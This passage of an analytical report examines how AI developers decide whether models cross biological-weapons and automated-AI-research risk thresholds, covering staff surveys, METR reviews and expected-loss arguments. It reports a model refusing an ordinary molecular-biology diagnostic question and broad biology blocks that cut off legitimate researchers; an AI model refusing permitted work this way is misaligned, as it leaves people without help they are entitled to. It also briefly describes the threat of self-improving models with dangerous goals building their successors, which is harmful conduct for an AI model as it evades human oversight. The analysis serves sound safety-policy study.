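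5. Verdicts will lean towards "not crossed", and any protections that a company adds earlier will be at its own discretion.

The third step treats two different cases as one. If a model cannot help with a necessary step in the process, and the team cannot manage that step by itself, then "not reached" is correct and there is no bias. But if the company is unsure whether the model can help, "not reached" may be wrong. Suppose the process has six steps and the company is 90% sure, independently, that the model can supply the expertise for each one. The chance that it can supply all six is 0.9⁶, or 53%, so a company that announced "not reached" because it could not confirm every step would be wrong more often than right.

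The argument also depends on what a company does when it is unsure. In 2025, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 even though every plan contained critical mistakes, because its policy then required those safeguards by default when it was unsure. The current policy has no such default, so the argument applies more strongly to CB-2 than it would have to the older thresholds.

The second step is also essential, because a demanding threshold favours a verdict of "not crossed" mainly when nobody can run the decisive test. OpenAI could run such a test for Astra in cybersecurity.

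The verdict on Mythos 5 partly fits the pattern. As the argument predicts, Anthropic relied in part on missing evidence, listing its inability to test the model's designs among the limitations behind its decision. But it gave more weight to findings of poor judgment and weak ideas, which separate groups of reviewers had observed in the model. Mowshowitz and the outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1, none of whom had a stake in the outcome, reached the same verdict about later models with similar faults.

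### Warning levels below the threshold

The same commentator proposed keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them. Each level would cover one bottleneck in the process and be based on something a company can measure, such as how long a team takes to finish a task or how much an expert has to correct. The company would commit in advance to which result triggers more protection. If that result occurred, the company would have to justify not acting, whereas now a critic has to show that the whole process is within reach. The commentator did not claim the expertise to define the levels and accepted that the approach would still involve judgment.

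Anthropic's results show how hard it would be to choose a trigger. A warning level could be set at the point where graders judge a team's 16 hours of work with a model to be equivalent to at least 20 working days. Mythos 5 would have reached that level in June, with 72.5 days, but the stronger Mythos 5.2 would not have in November, with 15, because the tasks were different. A trigger based on generalists beating specialists would have been met in June but not in September, when the task was the same and the model was slightly better, but the participants had changed.

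A company could avoid the first problem by keeping the task fixed and the second by using many more teams. But models eventually saturate a fixed task, and its details may leak into training data, so the company would need to introduce each new task while the old one is still useful and run both on the same model to compare them. More teams would require more specialists, who are scarce. Measuring how often experts have to correct the model may be more practical, because it tracks the weakness that the verdicts have actually depended on and gives many observations per session.

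Warning levels would have borderline cases too. But a mistake would do less harm if each level triggered only a modest response, such as an outside review or tighter access to one area of biology. Blocking nearly all biology questions is a large response that drew complaints from legitimate users, so a company would hesitate to do it on weak evidence. Commitments made in advance would also help only if companies kept them, and Anthropic rewrote CB-2 within four months of adopting it.

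Anthropic already acts as if it had a warning level. It applied the wider biology safeguards to Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 but not to Opus 5, which it considers weak enough in biology to be allowed to answer questions that Fable 5 may not. It has not published what separates the two groups, and its automated tests do not make the difference obvious. Anthropic described Opus 5 as its best model on the RNA task before Mythos 5.1. To put a warning level in writing, Anthropic would at least have to state which result put Opus 5 on one side and Mythos 5 on the other.

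## Verdicts that rest on staff judgment about automated AI research

Anthropic could ask outside specialists about novel weapons, but its own employees know the most about its AI research. It therefore also relies on them to judge whether a model has reached its threshold of being able to automate that research or greatly speed it up. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, based mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Nine months later, it announced that it had met a reworded version of the threshold.

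Anthropic gives automated AI research its own threshold because AI that improves AI could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. A company or government with a self-reinforcing lead might also upset the balance of power, and models with dangerous goals might do most of the research on their successors. In the August 2026 Risk Report, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic described the worst case as effective compute increasing between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year.

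### How the threshold changed

| Policy | When Anthropic considers the threshold reached |
|---|---|
| May 2025, AI R&D-4 | A model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic |
| May 2025, AI R&D-5 | Effective compute grows as much in one year as it did in two average years between 2018 and 2024, or about 1,000-fold |
| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
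| April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects twice the progress it would expect without significant help from AI, plausibly because of AI |
| July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be twice as fast as the best extended run before AI contributed significantly |

Doubling the pace of progress is harder than doubling what researchers get done. In the example in Anthropic's current policy, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. A year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress alone, algorithms would become nine times as efficient and the total gain would be 27-fold, only 1.5 times the normal pace. If computing power kept growing at its normal pace, algorithmic progress would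 have to be three times as fast to reach 81-fold.

Anthropic acknowledged in April that readers could have taken the February wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and said it had always meant progress in AI capabilities. The median employee surveyed about Opus 4.6 thought the model had doubled their productivity, which would have put it right at the threshold under the reading Anthropic rejected.

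The February rewrite also dropped the entry-level threshold. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that ruling out that a model had reached it was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". As with the threshold for novel weapons, the company removed this one as its models approached it. The removal had little practical effect, because reaching the threshold would have required ASL-3 security and a written case that the risk from misaligned models was acceptable. Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 protections, and Anthropic published a report on its sabotage risk anyway.

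The July change made the remaining threshold harder to reach. Suppose that progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year without AI, but AI kept it at the earlier record of ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace under the April wording, but progress would have to reach 81-fold a year to meet the July wording. Anthropic said it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace is a reason to expect more of the same. That is sensible for predicting an explosion in capabilities, but a company could hand most of its research to AI without meeting either part of the threshold, as long as some staff remained necessary and research kept getting harder.

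### The survey of 16 employees

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could rule out both research thresholds by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. By Opus 4.6, its models handled long software tasks well, and its harder tests were running out too. The February Risk Report from Anthropic gives three results:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | What it could still show |
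|---|---|---|
| Hard software problems from a public benchmark | 21.24 of 45 solved on average | Room to improve, but fixing software is only part of research |
| First internal research suite | At or near the maximum on most tasks | Little, because it was saturated |
| Second internal research suite | 0.613 | No longer ruled out entry-level ability, for which the line was 0.6 |

The designer of the second suite set its threshold by judgment, and the model passed that threshold by only 0.013, too little to settle the question either way.

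Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether better tools and supporting software could, within three months, turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. A yes meant the respondent put the probability above 50%. Anthropic included people in infrastructure and maintenance because earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users. Some respondents' experience was partly with earlier versions of the model.

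Anthropic reported that none of the 16 staff members thought the model met the threshold. The staff said it could not manage itself through a week of ambiguous work, knew too little about the organisation to set priorities, lacked taste, and struggled to revise plans when it learned something new. Their estimates of the productivity gain from using it ranged from 30% to 700%. None of them thought it was a bigger improvement over its predecessor than that model had been over the one before.

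The result became unanimous only after Anthropic followed up with five of the 16, who had first given answers other than "unlikely". Anthropic concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the original question, but Anthropic counted that person as a no because, it said, they were "clearly answering something different".

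Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low based on this evidence and an early attempt to track the pace of progress, though it had low confidence in the latter. Staff had answered a survey question about replacing one junior colleague, but Anthropic was now using their answers under a new policy about dramatically speeding up the work of whole teams. A model that can't replace a junior researcher can't replace all researchers, but it might still speed up their work.

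### METR's two reviews

The evaluation non-profit METR reviewed this part of the Risk Report between March and April 2026, with access to some unpublished material. It agreed that the risk was very low but did not think Anthropic had shown this. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR explained that it had relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. Given only the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating.

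Its most damaging criticism was that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as anything below 50%. Fifteen people who each put the chance at 45%, an alarming estimate, would have produced the same published result as fifteen who each put it at 1%.

METR also thought the wording might have encouraged low answers. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that it would help rule ASL-4 in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Following up only with the five people who gave worrying answers could have had the same effect, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in Anthropic's summaries of those conversations. Even without pressure, the follow-ups could correct only answers that were mistakenly worrying. Nobody would have followed up with someone who misread the question and wrongly ticked "unlikely".

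METR also raised two objections that went beyond the survey. Anthropic had assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was likely but wanted Anthropic to argue for it. Anthropic had also treated ruling out full automation as enough, but METR pointed out that progress could still accelerate dramatically if models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

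METR published two versions of its review and recommended that readers use the original. The original faulted Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a no. The updated version removed that criticism, and a smaller one about wording, because METR expected Anthropic to correct both. The Risk Report would now say that one person had not answered directly, and that the question had allowed only for "modest" improvements to the software around the model. These corrections made the description of the survey more accurate but did not make the survey better evidence.

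### What staff judgment is worth

Anthropic's staff had used the model for real work, which no test suite reproduces. An employee who sees a model lose track of a vague assignment after two days has learned something that a test of two-hour tasks can't show. The reasons staff gave are therefore more useful than the count of yes and no answers, because Anthropic can check whether the next model still has the specific weaknesses staff described.

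The unanimous result is weaker evidence than it seems. The sixteen respondents are colleagues who share tools, habits and assumptions about what a model can do, so they are likely to make similar errors. If those errors had a correlation of 0.5, a hypothetical figure, the usual correction would make the sixteen answers equivalent to about two independent opinions (16/(1 + 15 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9). With the same correlation, the answers of 100 colleagues would still be equivalent to fewer than two. More respondents would average out individual errors, but Anthropic would need people with different experience to correct a shared blind spot.

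Employees may also be poor judges of how much AI helps them. After running randomised trials on software developers' productivity, METR was sceptical that people answer such questions accurately. It was even more sceptical that staff could estimate the most anyone could gain from a model they had used only briefly. The range from 30% to 700% may reflect real differences between jobs, but it gives little reason to think that staff applied a common standard.

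Staff also have a stake in the company, which gives them an incentive to say no. That incentive was probably mild in this case, because the policy's main requirements were already in place. Employees would face far more pressure if their verdict would force the company to delay a release.

METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and either an option for "very unlikely", such as below 1%, or a blank where respondents could enter any percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to describe what access respondents had to the model and for how long. Anthropic could go further by having an outsider ask everyone, including those who said no, the same follow-up questions. It could also score the answers, which are forecasts about the next three months, by checking afterward whether anyone had built the replacement. That would help it learn which employees to trust next time. It could check staff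 estimates of productivity by having some staff do comparable tasks with and without the model.

### Can a model replace the senior researchers?

By the time it assessed Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic was asking whether a model could replace its entire research staff, including the most senior. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic added a test called CoBench. As Zvi Mowshowitz describes it, models try to find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. The test excludes problems that Claude Mythos Preview solved reliably. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could replace its researchers.

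Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, and Model 2, an unreleased internal model, scored 62.8%. Removing the problems that were easy for Mythos Preview should have favoured Mythos 5, yet Mythos 5 still scored lower. A gap of a few points is therefore probably weak evidence of which model is the better researcher.

The same filter makes the models look further from replacing staff than they may be. If the filter removed half of the original problems and Model 2 could solve all of the removed ones, it would score about 81% on the full set. The 85% threshold allows for this only if Anthropic considered the filter when setting it.

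CoBench may also overstate a model's ability, since somebody had already judged each problem worth solving and found that it had a solution. Senior researchers spend much of their time deciding what to work on and when to give up, and a model could pass 85% and still be bad at both.

Even a perfect test of substitution would give a late warning. If models did 90% of the work almost instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their usual speed, a project could finish ten times as fast while the staff remained irreplaceable. The threshold's other part, the pace of progress, is therefore more important as an early warning. Staff opinion had also shifted by August. Mowshowitz reads the report as saying that substantial numbers of engineers were beginning to say models might fully replace junior employees within several months.

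### Has AI doubled the pace of progress?

To measure how fast its models are improving, Anthropic combines their benchmark results into a single capability index and extrapolates the past trend. In August, its Opus models were on the trend line and its Mythos models were several months ahead of it, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic did not think AI had caused the jump to Mythos.

The index can miss the improvements that matter most for research. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on it, which Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress. But Model 2 scored 12.5 points higher on CoBench, and Anthropic's staff found it noticeably better for their own work. A company that trained models mainly to do research could accelerate sharply while its models' index scores stayed close to the old trend.

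Averages also take time to move. If the pace doubles overnight and a company measures it over the previous 12 months, the measured pace will have risen by only 25% after three months and will not show the full doubling for a year. A shorter window would react sooner, but a single unusually good model could then look like a lasting change.

Even a clear doubling in the pace of progress could have causes other than AI. Anthropic has also been adding staff and computing power, and nobody can observe how fast it would have progressed without AI. Its policy requires only that AI is a plausible main cause, which is a low bar. Choosing the earlier period to compare with is harder. If AI was already speeding up research in that period, the comparison will understate AI's effect.

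### From "not met" to "met"

The August report concluded that the doubling threshold had not been met, but Anthropic was less confident than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) later agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

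METR published a broader investigation on the same day, 5 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's central estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. On this estimate alone, the true pace is roughly as likely to be below the threshold as above it, because 1.3 and 3 are about equally far from 2 as ratios.

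Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so readers could not see details that might have narrowed the disagreement. Seeing the redacted evidence did not settle the matter for METR either, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations remained unsure how to combine it.

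The next day, Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, which the company had just told investors it "may imminently meet". Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation and saw only the public version.

Two Anthropic documents then appeared to contradict each other, as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that it had determined the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

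Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a model and the other is about the company's direction. The policy allows for this by counting a doubling that Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]". Acting on a forecast avoids waiting for a trend to be measured, which is valuable when the danger is that progress will compound. But the forecast rests on the judgment of Anthropic's staff, and it is even harder for outsiders to check than a survey whose questions and answers are known.

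The determination's requirements are less clear. Anthropic planned to have several protections ready by the time its models reached the threshold, including ambitious security projects and AI analysis of comprehensive logs from its own development work. In August, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was not close to completing them all. The policy also requires an outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports that cover a "highly capable" model, one that crosses this threshold. If Anthropic has met the threshold only through models it expects to build, it could argue that no current model triggers the review requirement.

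### OpenAI's higher bar for acceleration

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

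In February 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex had not reached High in self-improvement, but treated it as High in cybersecurity. That verdict predates GPT-6 Astra and is weak evidence about OpenAI's more recent models.

OpenAI's High threshold lends itself to the same kind of evidence as Anthropic's survey, because researchers can judge well whether a model is as useful as a good assistant, though they may misjudge how much faster it makes them. The pace required for Critical is easier to observe but much more demanding than Anthropic's, at five times the earlier speed rather than twice. Anthropic could therefore announce that its threshold had been reached while OpenAI announced that Critical had not, even if both companies measured the same acceleration and agreed on its cause.

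## Arguments for and against treating doubtful cases as dangerous

In most of the doubtful biology cases of 2025 and 2026, the developer added stronger safeguards without determining that the model had reached the threshold that required them. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos 5, and OpenAI did it for ChatGPT agent. The argument for this precaution is that the harm could be catastrophic and irreversible, tests can miss dangerous abilities, and safeguards are a small burden by comparison. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that if the company was unsure whether it could rule out that Opus 4 would help a novice terrorist, it wanted to "bias towards caution".

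Few people would reject these premises outright, but people disagree about how large and how likely the harm is and how much the safeguards cost, so it helps to put the argument in numbers.

### The expected-loss rule

Let p be the chance that the model has the dangerous capability, and L the harm to expect if it does and the developer adds no safeguards. Let C be the cost of the safeguards and r the share of the harm they prevent. Without safeguards the expected loss is pL. With them it is C + p(1 − r)L, because the developer pays the cost in every case and some of the harm still gets through. The safeguards are worth having when the second figure is smaller, which means when

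p > C/(rL).

C has to include everything society loses, such as research that the safeguards block, and not only the developer's own expenses. With C = 1, L = 50 and r = 0.6, the right-hand side is 1/30, or about 3.3%. A developer facing those figures should add the safeguards even if it thinks the model is very probably harmless. Waiting for proof would be a serious mistake, and so would treating a capability as ruled out once its chance fell to 10%, as the hypothetical developer C did.

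The answer moves a long way when the inputs change:

| Situation (invented figures) | C | r | L | Add safeguards when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 0.6 | 50 | 3.3% |
| Safeguards block much useful research | 10 | 0.6 | 50 | 33% |
| Attackers can easily turn to another model | 1 | 0.1 | 50 | 20% |
| Both of these problems | 10 | 0.1 | 50 | Never |
| Harm a thousand times as large | 1 | 0.6 | 50,000 | 0.003% |

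The last row shows a weakness in the argument. Anyone who assumes a large enough harm can justify safeguards on any model, because no realistic test could bring p below one in 30,000. Irreversibility is a good reason to set L high, since a company can lift a mistaken restriction but can't undo an epidemic. But L still needs a limit, and anyone who uses the rule has to estimate it.

### How large the harm might be

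Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made such an estimate for one scenario, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Righetti assumes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them write workable attack plans. Without further safeguards, the annual chance of such an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion.

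Six specialists and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Their median estimates were somewhat lower, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths rising by 6,000.

Suppose a developer accepts Righetti's estimate of 12,000 expected deaths a year, thinks there is a 10% chance that its model gives this much help, and expects its safeguards to prevent 60% of the harm. The safeguards would prevent 720 expected deaths a year (0.1 × 0.6 × 12,000), a benefit worth about $6 billion on the same valuation. That is a strong case for classifiers that cost a company a few million dollars to run, but a weaker one for restrictions that delay medical research across the world.

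Righetti's 90% range for yearly deaths in the AI scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Such wide uncertainty probably strengthens the case for precaution. An expected-loss rule uses the average, but Righetti's central figures appear to be medians, and in a distribution this skewed the average is higher than the median. If the uncertainty is lognormal, the average increase in deaths would be roughly three to six times the central estimate of 12,000.

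Much of the doubt is about how many people would attempt an attack. Righetti assumes that, depending on their training, between one in 50 million and one in 3 million capable people would try to make such a virus in a given year. No capability test can check this assumption. There is some evidence that the wider danger is real. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*, Anthropic blocked scientists in September 2026 who had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. But CB-1 concerns untrained attackers, and using a model in these ways doesn't show that the scientists intended to develop weapons.

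### How far tests can be wrong

There is plenty of support for the claim that tests miss abilities, some of it from developers. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that it had found oversights late in its testing that put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do. However, tests miss abilities in every model, including those that worry nobody, so this alone can't justify safeguards, and the argument for them depends on how often a test misses abilities.

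Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is dangerous, and the model then fails the test. A harmless model would always fail, but a dangerous one would also fail 30% of the time because of poor elicitation. After the test, the chance that the model is dangerous is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.80), or 7%. That is above the 3.3% threshold in the starting case, so the developer should still add the safeguards. It could leave them off only if the test missed fewer than about 14% of dangerous models. Developers rarely know the miss rate of their own tests, and knowing it would be more useful to them than another benchmark score.

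### What the restrictions on Fable 5 cost

The premise that safeguards have few drawbacks was sound for Opus 4, whose classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, so the premise was much less sound for that model.

Anthropic passes questions blocked on Fable 5 to Claude Opus 5, a weaker model, so users lose only the difference between the two. For a student asking about cell division, that difference is small. Even so, Anthropic knew the restrictions would frustrate legitimate users, and it deliberately blocked a margin of questions that were very likely harmless. The August retraining largely solved this problem for patients, students and doctors but did little for professional researchers.

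Those researchers may be losing a lot. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the unrestricted Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to bind to 12 targets, an early step in making many drugs. Outside laboratories found that nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. Anthropic has set up a programme with the US government to give vetted life scientists the full model, but in September only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1. By the time Anthropic published *Claude Mythos 5.2*, researchers could apply for access.

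OpenAI has a similar arrangement. It acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work, and it offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have a contract with it. Schemes like these reduce the burden of precaution, though probably more for large American laboratories than for small or foreign ones.

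A small test suggests that restrictions can hinder legitimate research without keeping the information out of reach. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher and a molecular biologist colleague asked several models how a chemical treatment removes human cells from patient samples so that laboratories can read the microbes' DNA. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Two Chinese models with downloadable weights, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each wrote a report that the biologist graded at 85%, above the 75% for Claude Opus 5. DeepSeek's report took three and a half minutes and cost five cents.

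This was a single question, graded by the person who wrote it. It shows that refusals can block ordinary diagnostic research (a higher C) and that researchers can get the answer elsewhere. It is less clear whether attackers can do the same (a lower r). A good answer to a harmless question doesn't show that an open model is equally useful for making a weapon, where the hardest steps may need abilities that only the strongest models have. But that gap may not last. If restrictions run for two years and an equally capable open model appears after six months, they prevent harm for only a quarter of that time. In the starting case, r would fall from 0.6 to 0.15, and the level of doubt needed to justify safeguards would rise from 3.3% to 13%.

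Whether Anthropic was right to block so much depends on the alternative. The block was less restrictive than delaying the release until a more precise classifier was ready, which would have kept the model from everybody, including the great majority who never ask about biology. But it was more restrictive than the narrower ASL-3 classifiers that Anthropic already had. Suppose that narrow classifiers give up 1 unit of benefit and prevent 40% of a harm of 50 units, while a near-total block gives up 6 units and prevents 70%. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the narrow classifiers are worth having when p exceeds 1/(0.4 × 50), or 5%. The block prevents an extra 30% of the harm but gives up 5 more units of benefit, so it is worth adding only when p exceeds 5/(0.3 × 50), or 33%.

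A model whose danger is in doubt may therefore warrant only one of the two precautions. This is also the best argument for the graded approach in *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, because a developer with only one strong response will tend to use it too early or too late.

### Precautions that one company cannot take alone

Precaution adds the least burden when the safeguards already exist. OpenAI had most of its biology protections running before it rated GPT-5 as High, so the rating added very little burden and very little doubt was needed to justify it. Anthropic likewise found that it could put ASL-3 in place without other developers doing the same, at a reasonable cost to the company.

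Anthropic does not expect this to stay true at higher levels. Its example is the most demanding security standard drawn up by the research organisation RAND, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND thinks meeting this standard is "currently not possible" and will probably take help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have written easier requirements for its later safety levels, but thought that would defeat their purpose.

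If the safeguards don't exist, the only precaution left is to pause, and the value of pausing depends on what rivals do. Suppose a pause costs a company 40 and the possible harm is 500. If rivals carry on with similar models, the pause might prevent only 10% of the harm, so it would be worthwhile only if p exceeded 80%. If all the companies paused and together prevented 60% of the harm, each could justify its own cost once p exceeded about 13%. For a company acting alone, the argument for precaution is therefore weakest in the cases where the danger is greatest.

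Anthropic uses much the same reasoning in its current policy, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if every competitor that has one, or soon will, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. In both situations, a delay would prevent more of the harm than it would in an open race.

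This argument is dangerous because every developer can make it about the others. If five developers each conclude that their own safeguards would achieve little because the other four have none, all five release unprotected models, even though they might all have preferred that everyone use safeguards. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by requiring the company to admit when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

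### Whether precaution ends inquiry

Once a developer has put safeguards in place, it has less reason to find out whether the model needed them. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic described the question of whether a model has crossed a threshold as "less load-bearing" when mitigations already keep the risk low. In September, it added that it may skip expensive work such as uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. Critics can fairly object that a company could spend years treating one model after another as dangerous without learning whether any of them was.

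The expected-loss rule gives the company a decent reply, at least when its safeguards cost little. Suppose that p is 40% and the safeguards are already on. A perfect test would be worth at most 0.6 × C, because a dangerous result would change nothing, and a harmless result, which has a 60% chance, would let the company drop the safeguards and save C. That would not justify an eight-week laboratory trial if the safeguard is a narrow classifier that hardly anyone notices, but it might justify several if the safeguards shut biologists out of the best model.

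So the worry applies more to broad restrictions like Fable 5's than to the original ASL-3 classifiers. Anthropic's record on this is fairly good. After deciding to restrict biology on Mythos 5, it still tested Mythos 5.1 with expert questioning and another crop protection exercise, and it published enough for outsiders to write *Review of the CB risk determination*. It did far less to settle the older doubt about CB-1, relying on automated tests that had mostly become too easy for its models.

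The calculation also includes only the answer's value to the company. A clear finding about Opus 4 would have helped other developers judge similar models, and governments would have learned whether novices could already get dangerous help. Since the company pays for the trial and others receive much of the benefit, it will run fewer trials than the public should want. Public funding for the trials would be a better remedy than asking companies to withhold safeguards until they know more.

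### Why the warnings persuade so few people

Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would help it press other developers and governments to act, but in February 2026 it said that its doubts about its own models made for "a weak external case".

Being unable to rule out a danger may be reason enough for a company to take precautions with its own product, but a legislator asked to impose costs on everybody will want to know how likely the danger is. Kaplan told TIME that Opus 4 was "close enough that we can't rule it out", which a sceptic could take to mean a 40% chance or a 1% chance.

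However, Anthropic blames the political climate as well as the uncertain evidence. The climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and clearer results might not have changed that. The example partly succeeded, because some other companies adopted similar classifiers for biological weapons. Even if the doubt remains, a developer could strengthen its case by publishing its own estimates of p, L, C and r. Outsiders who disagreed could then replace a number and see whether the conclusion changed, as Righetti's readers can do with an online copy of that model.

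Repeated warnings are another problem, because a sensible precaution will usually turn out to have been unnecessary. If a company acts whenever p exceeds 3.3%, a model at that level is harmless 29 times in 30. Even when p is 10% each time, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that five separate precautions all involve harmless models. After five warnings and no disaster, the public can't tell whether the safeguards worked or there was never any danger, and it may reasonably start to pay less attention.

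Some people suspect a commercial motive too. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiology writer Katelyn Jetelina asked whether that month's warnings about AI were accurate, a ploy to raise a company's valuation before it sold shares, or a distraction from less popular subjects. Jetelina did not know, but guessed that the truth was somewhere in the middle. Companies sometimes invite the suspicion by explaining safeguards in language that would also suit an advertisement. When the system flags a biology session, Opus 5.5 users see a notice, quoted by bede.im, that says the model has stronger safeguards because it is "more capable".

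The idea that precautions are marketing explains some of them better than others. Talking about danger takes little effort and may impress investors. Blocking nearly all biology requests on a flagship product annoys paying customers and sends some of them to competitors, so it is better evidence that the company believes its own warning, though not that the warning is correct. Developers could also do more to keep people from mistaking a precaution for a finding of danger. For example, they could use the same words in interviews as in the system card, and when they decide a precaution was unnecessary, they could announce that as prominently as they announced the precaution.

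### When a precaution should end

Such an announcement would require a rule for when to end precautions, and developers have said little about what that rule would be. Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic could return Opus 4 to ASL-2 after further testing, but did not say what result would be enough. In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic promised to keep its CB-1 protections at least as robust over time, but did not say what result would end them.

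A fixed review date would be better than a fixed expiry date. With an expiry date, the safeguards would lapse because nobody had run the decisive trial, even though the evidence was no more reassuring than when the company applied them. Anthropic already publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. For each precautionary designation, it could add its current estimate of p, the number of legitimate requests the safeguards have blocked, and whether attackers can now get the same help elsewhere.

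The rule also indicates how strong the evidence for lifting a designation should be. To bring p down from 40% to 3.3%, the odds that the model is dangerous must fall from 2:3 to 1:29, so the evidence must be about 19 times as likely if the model is harmless as if it is dangerous. A trial that would catch a dangerous model 95% of the time and clear a harmless one 95% of the time provides almost exactly that ratio (0.95/0.05). The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. If a doubling would make a model dangerous, a null result from a trial like that has a ratio of about 1.5 (0.95/0.64) and lowers p only to 31%.

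The evidence also has to be recent. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the conversations between that trial's participants and the models. They found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way of joining them, while a 2026 model got both right. Evidence that the 2025 models gave novices little help therefore can't justify removing safeguards from their successors. It is safer to draw conclusions about older models from newer ones. If a large, well-elicited trial showed that a newer and stronger model gave novices no meaningful help, the company could lift the designation on its weaker predecessors too.

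A company might also drop a restriction because open models have caught up and the restriction no longer prevents much harm, even if the company has learned nothing new about its own model. That can be a legitimate reason, but the company should state it plainly. Otherwise the public will conclude that the model turned out to be harmless, when the danger may have spread.

Better safeguards can make it less urgent to decide whether a doubtful model is dangerous. When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's classifiers, it made the precaution less burdensome without changing its judgment of the model. It can relax the safeguards further in stages, first giving vetted researchers full access, then watching for misuse before it admits more people. If it turns out to be wrong about a model it runs on its own computers, it can restore the safeguards the same day. A developer that publishes its model's weights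 cannot do this, so it should need much stronger evidence before it treats a doubtful model as safe.

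## Who makes the decision and who should

In nearly every doubtful case of 2025 and 2026, the developer itself decided what the evidence about its model meant. The developer knew the model best, but it also had the most to lose from a delayed release. The main exception came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw the newly released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

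### How the developers decide

At Anthropic, staff specialists assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Colleagues then check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report with these comments and decide together whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The policy has no rule for when they disagree.

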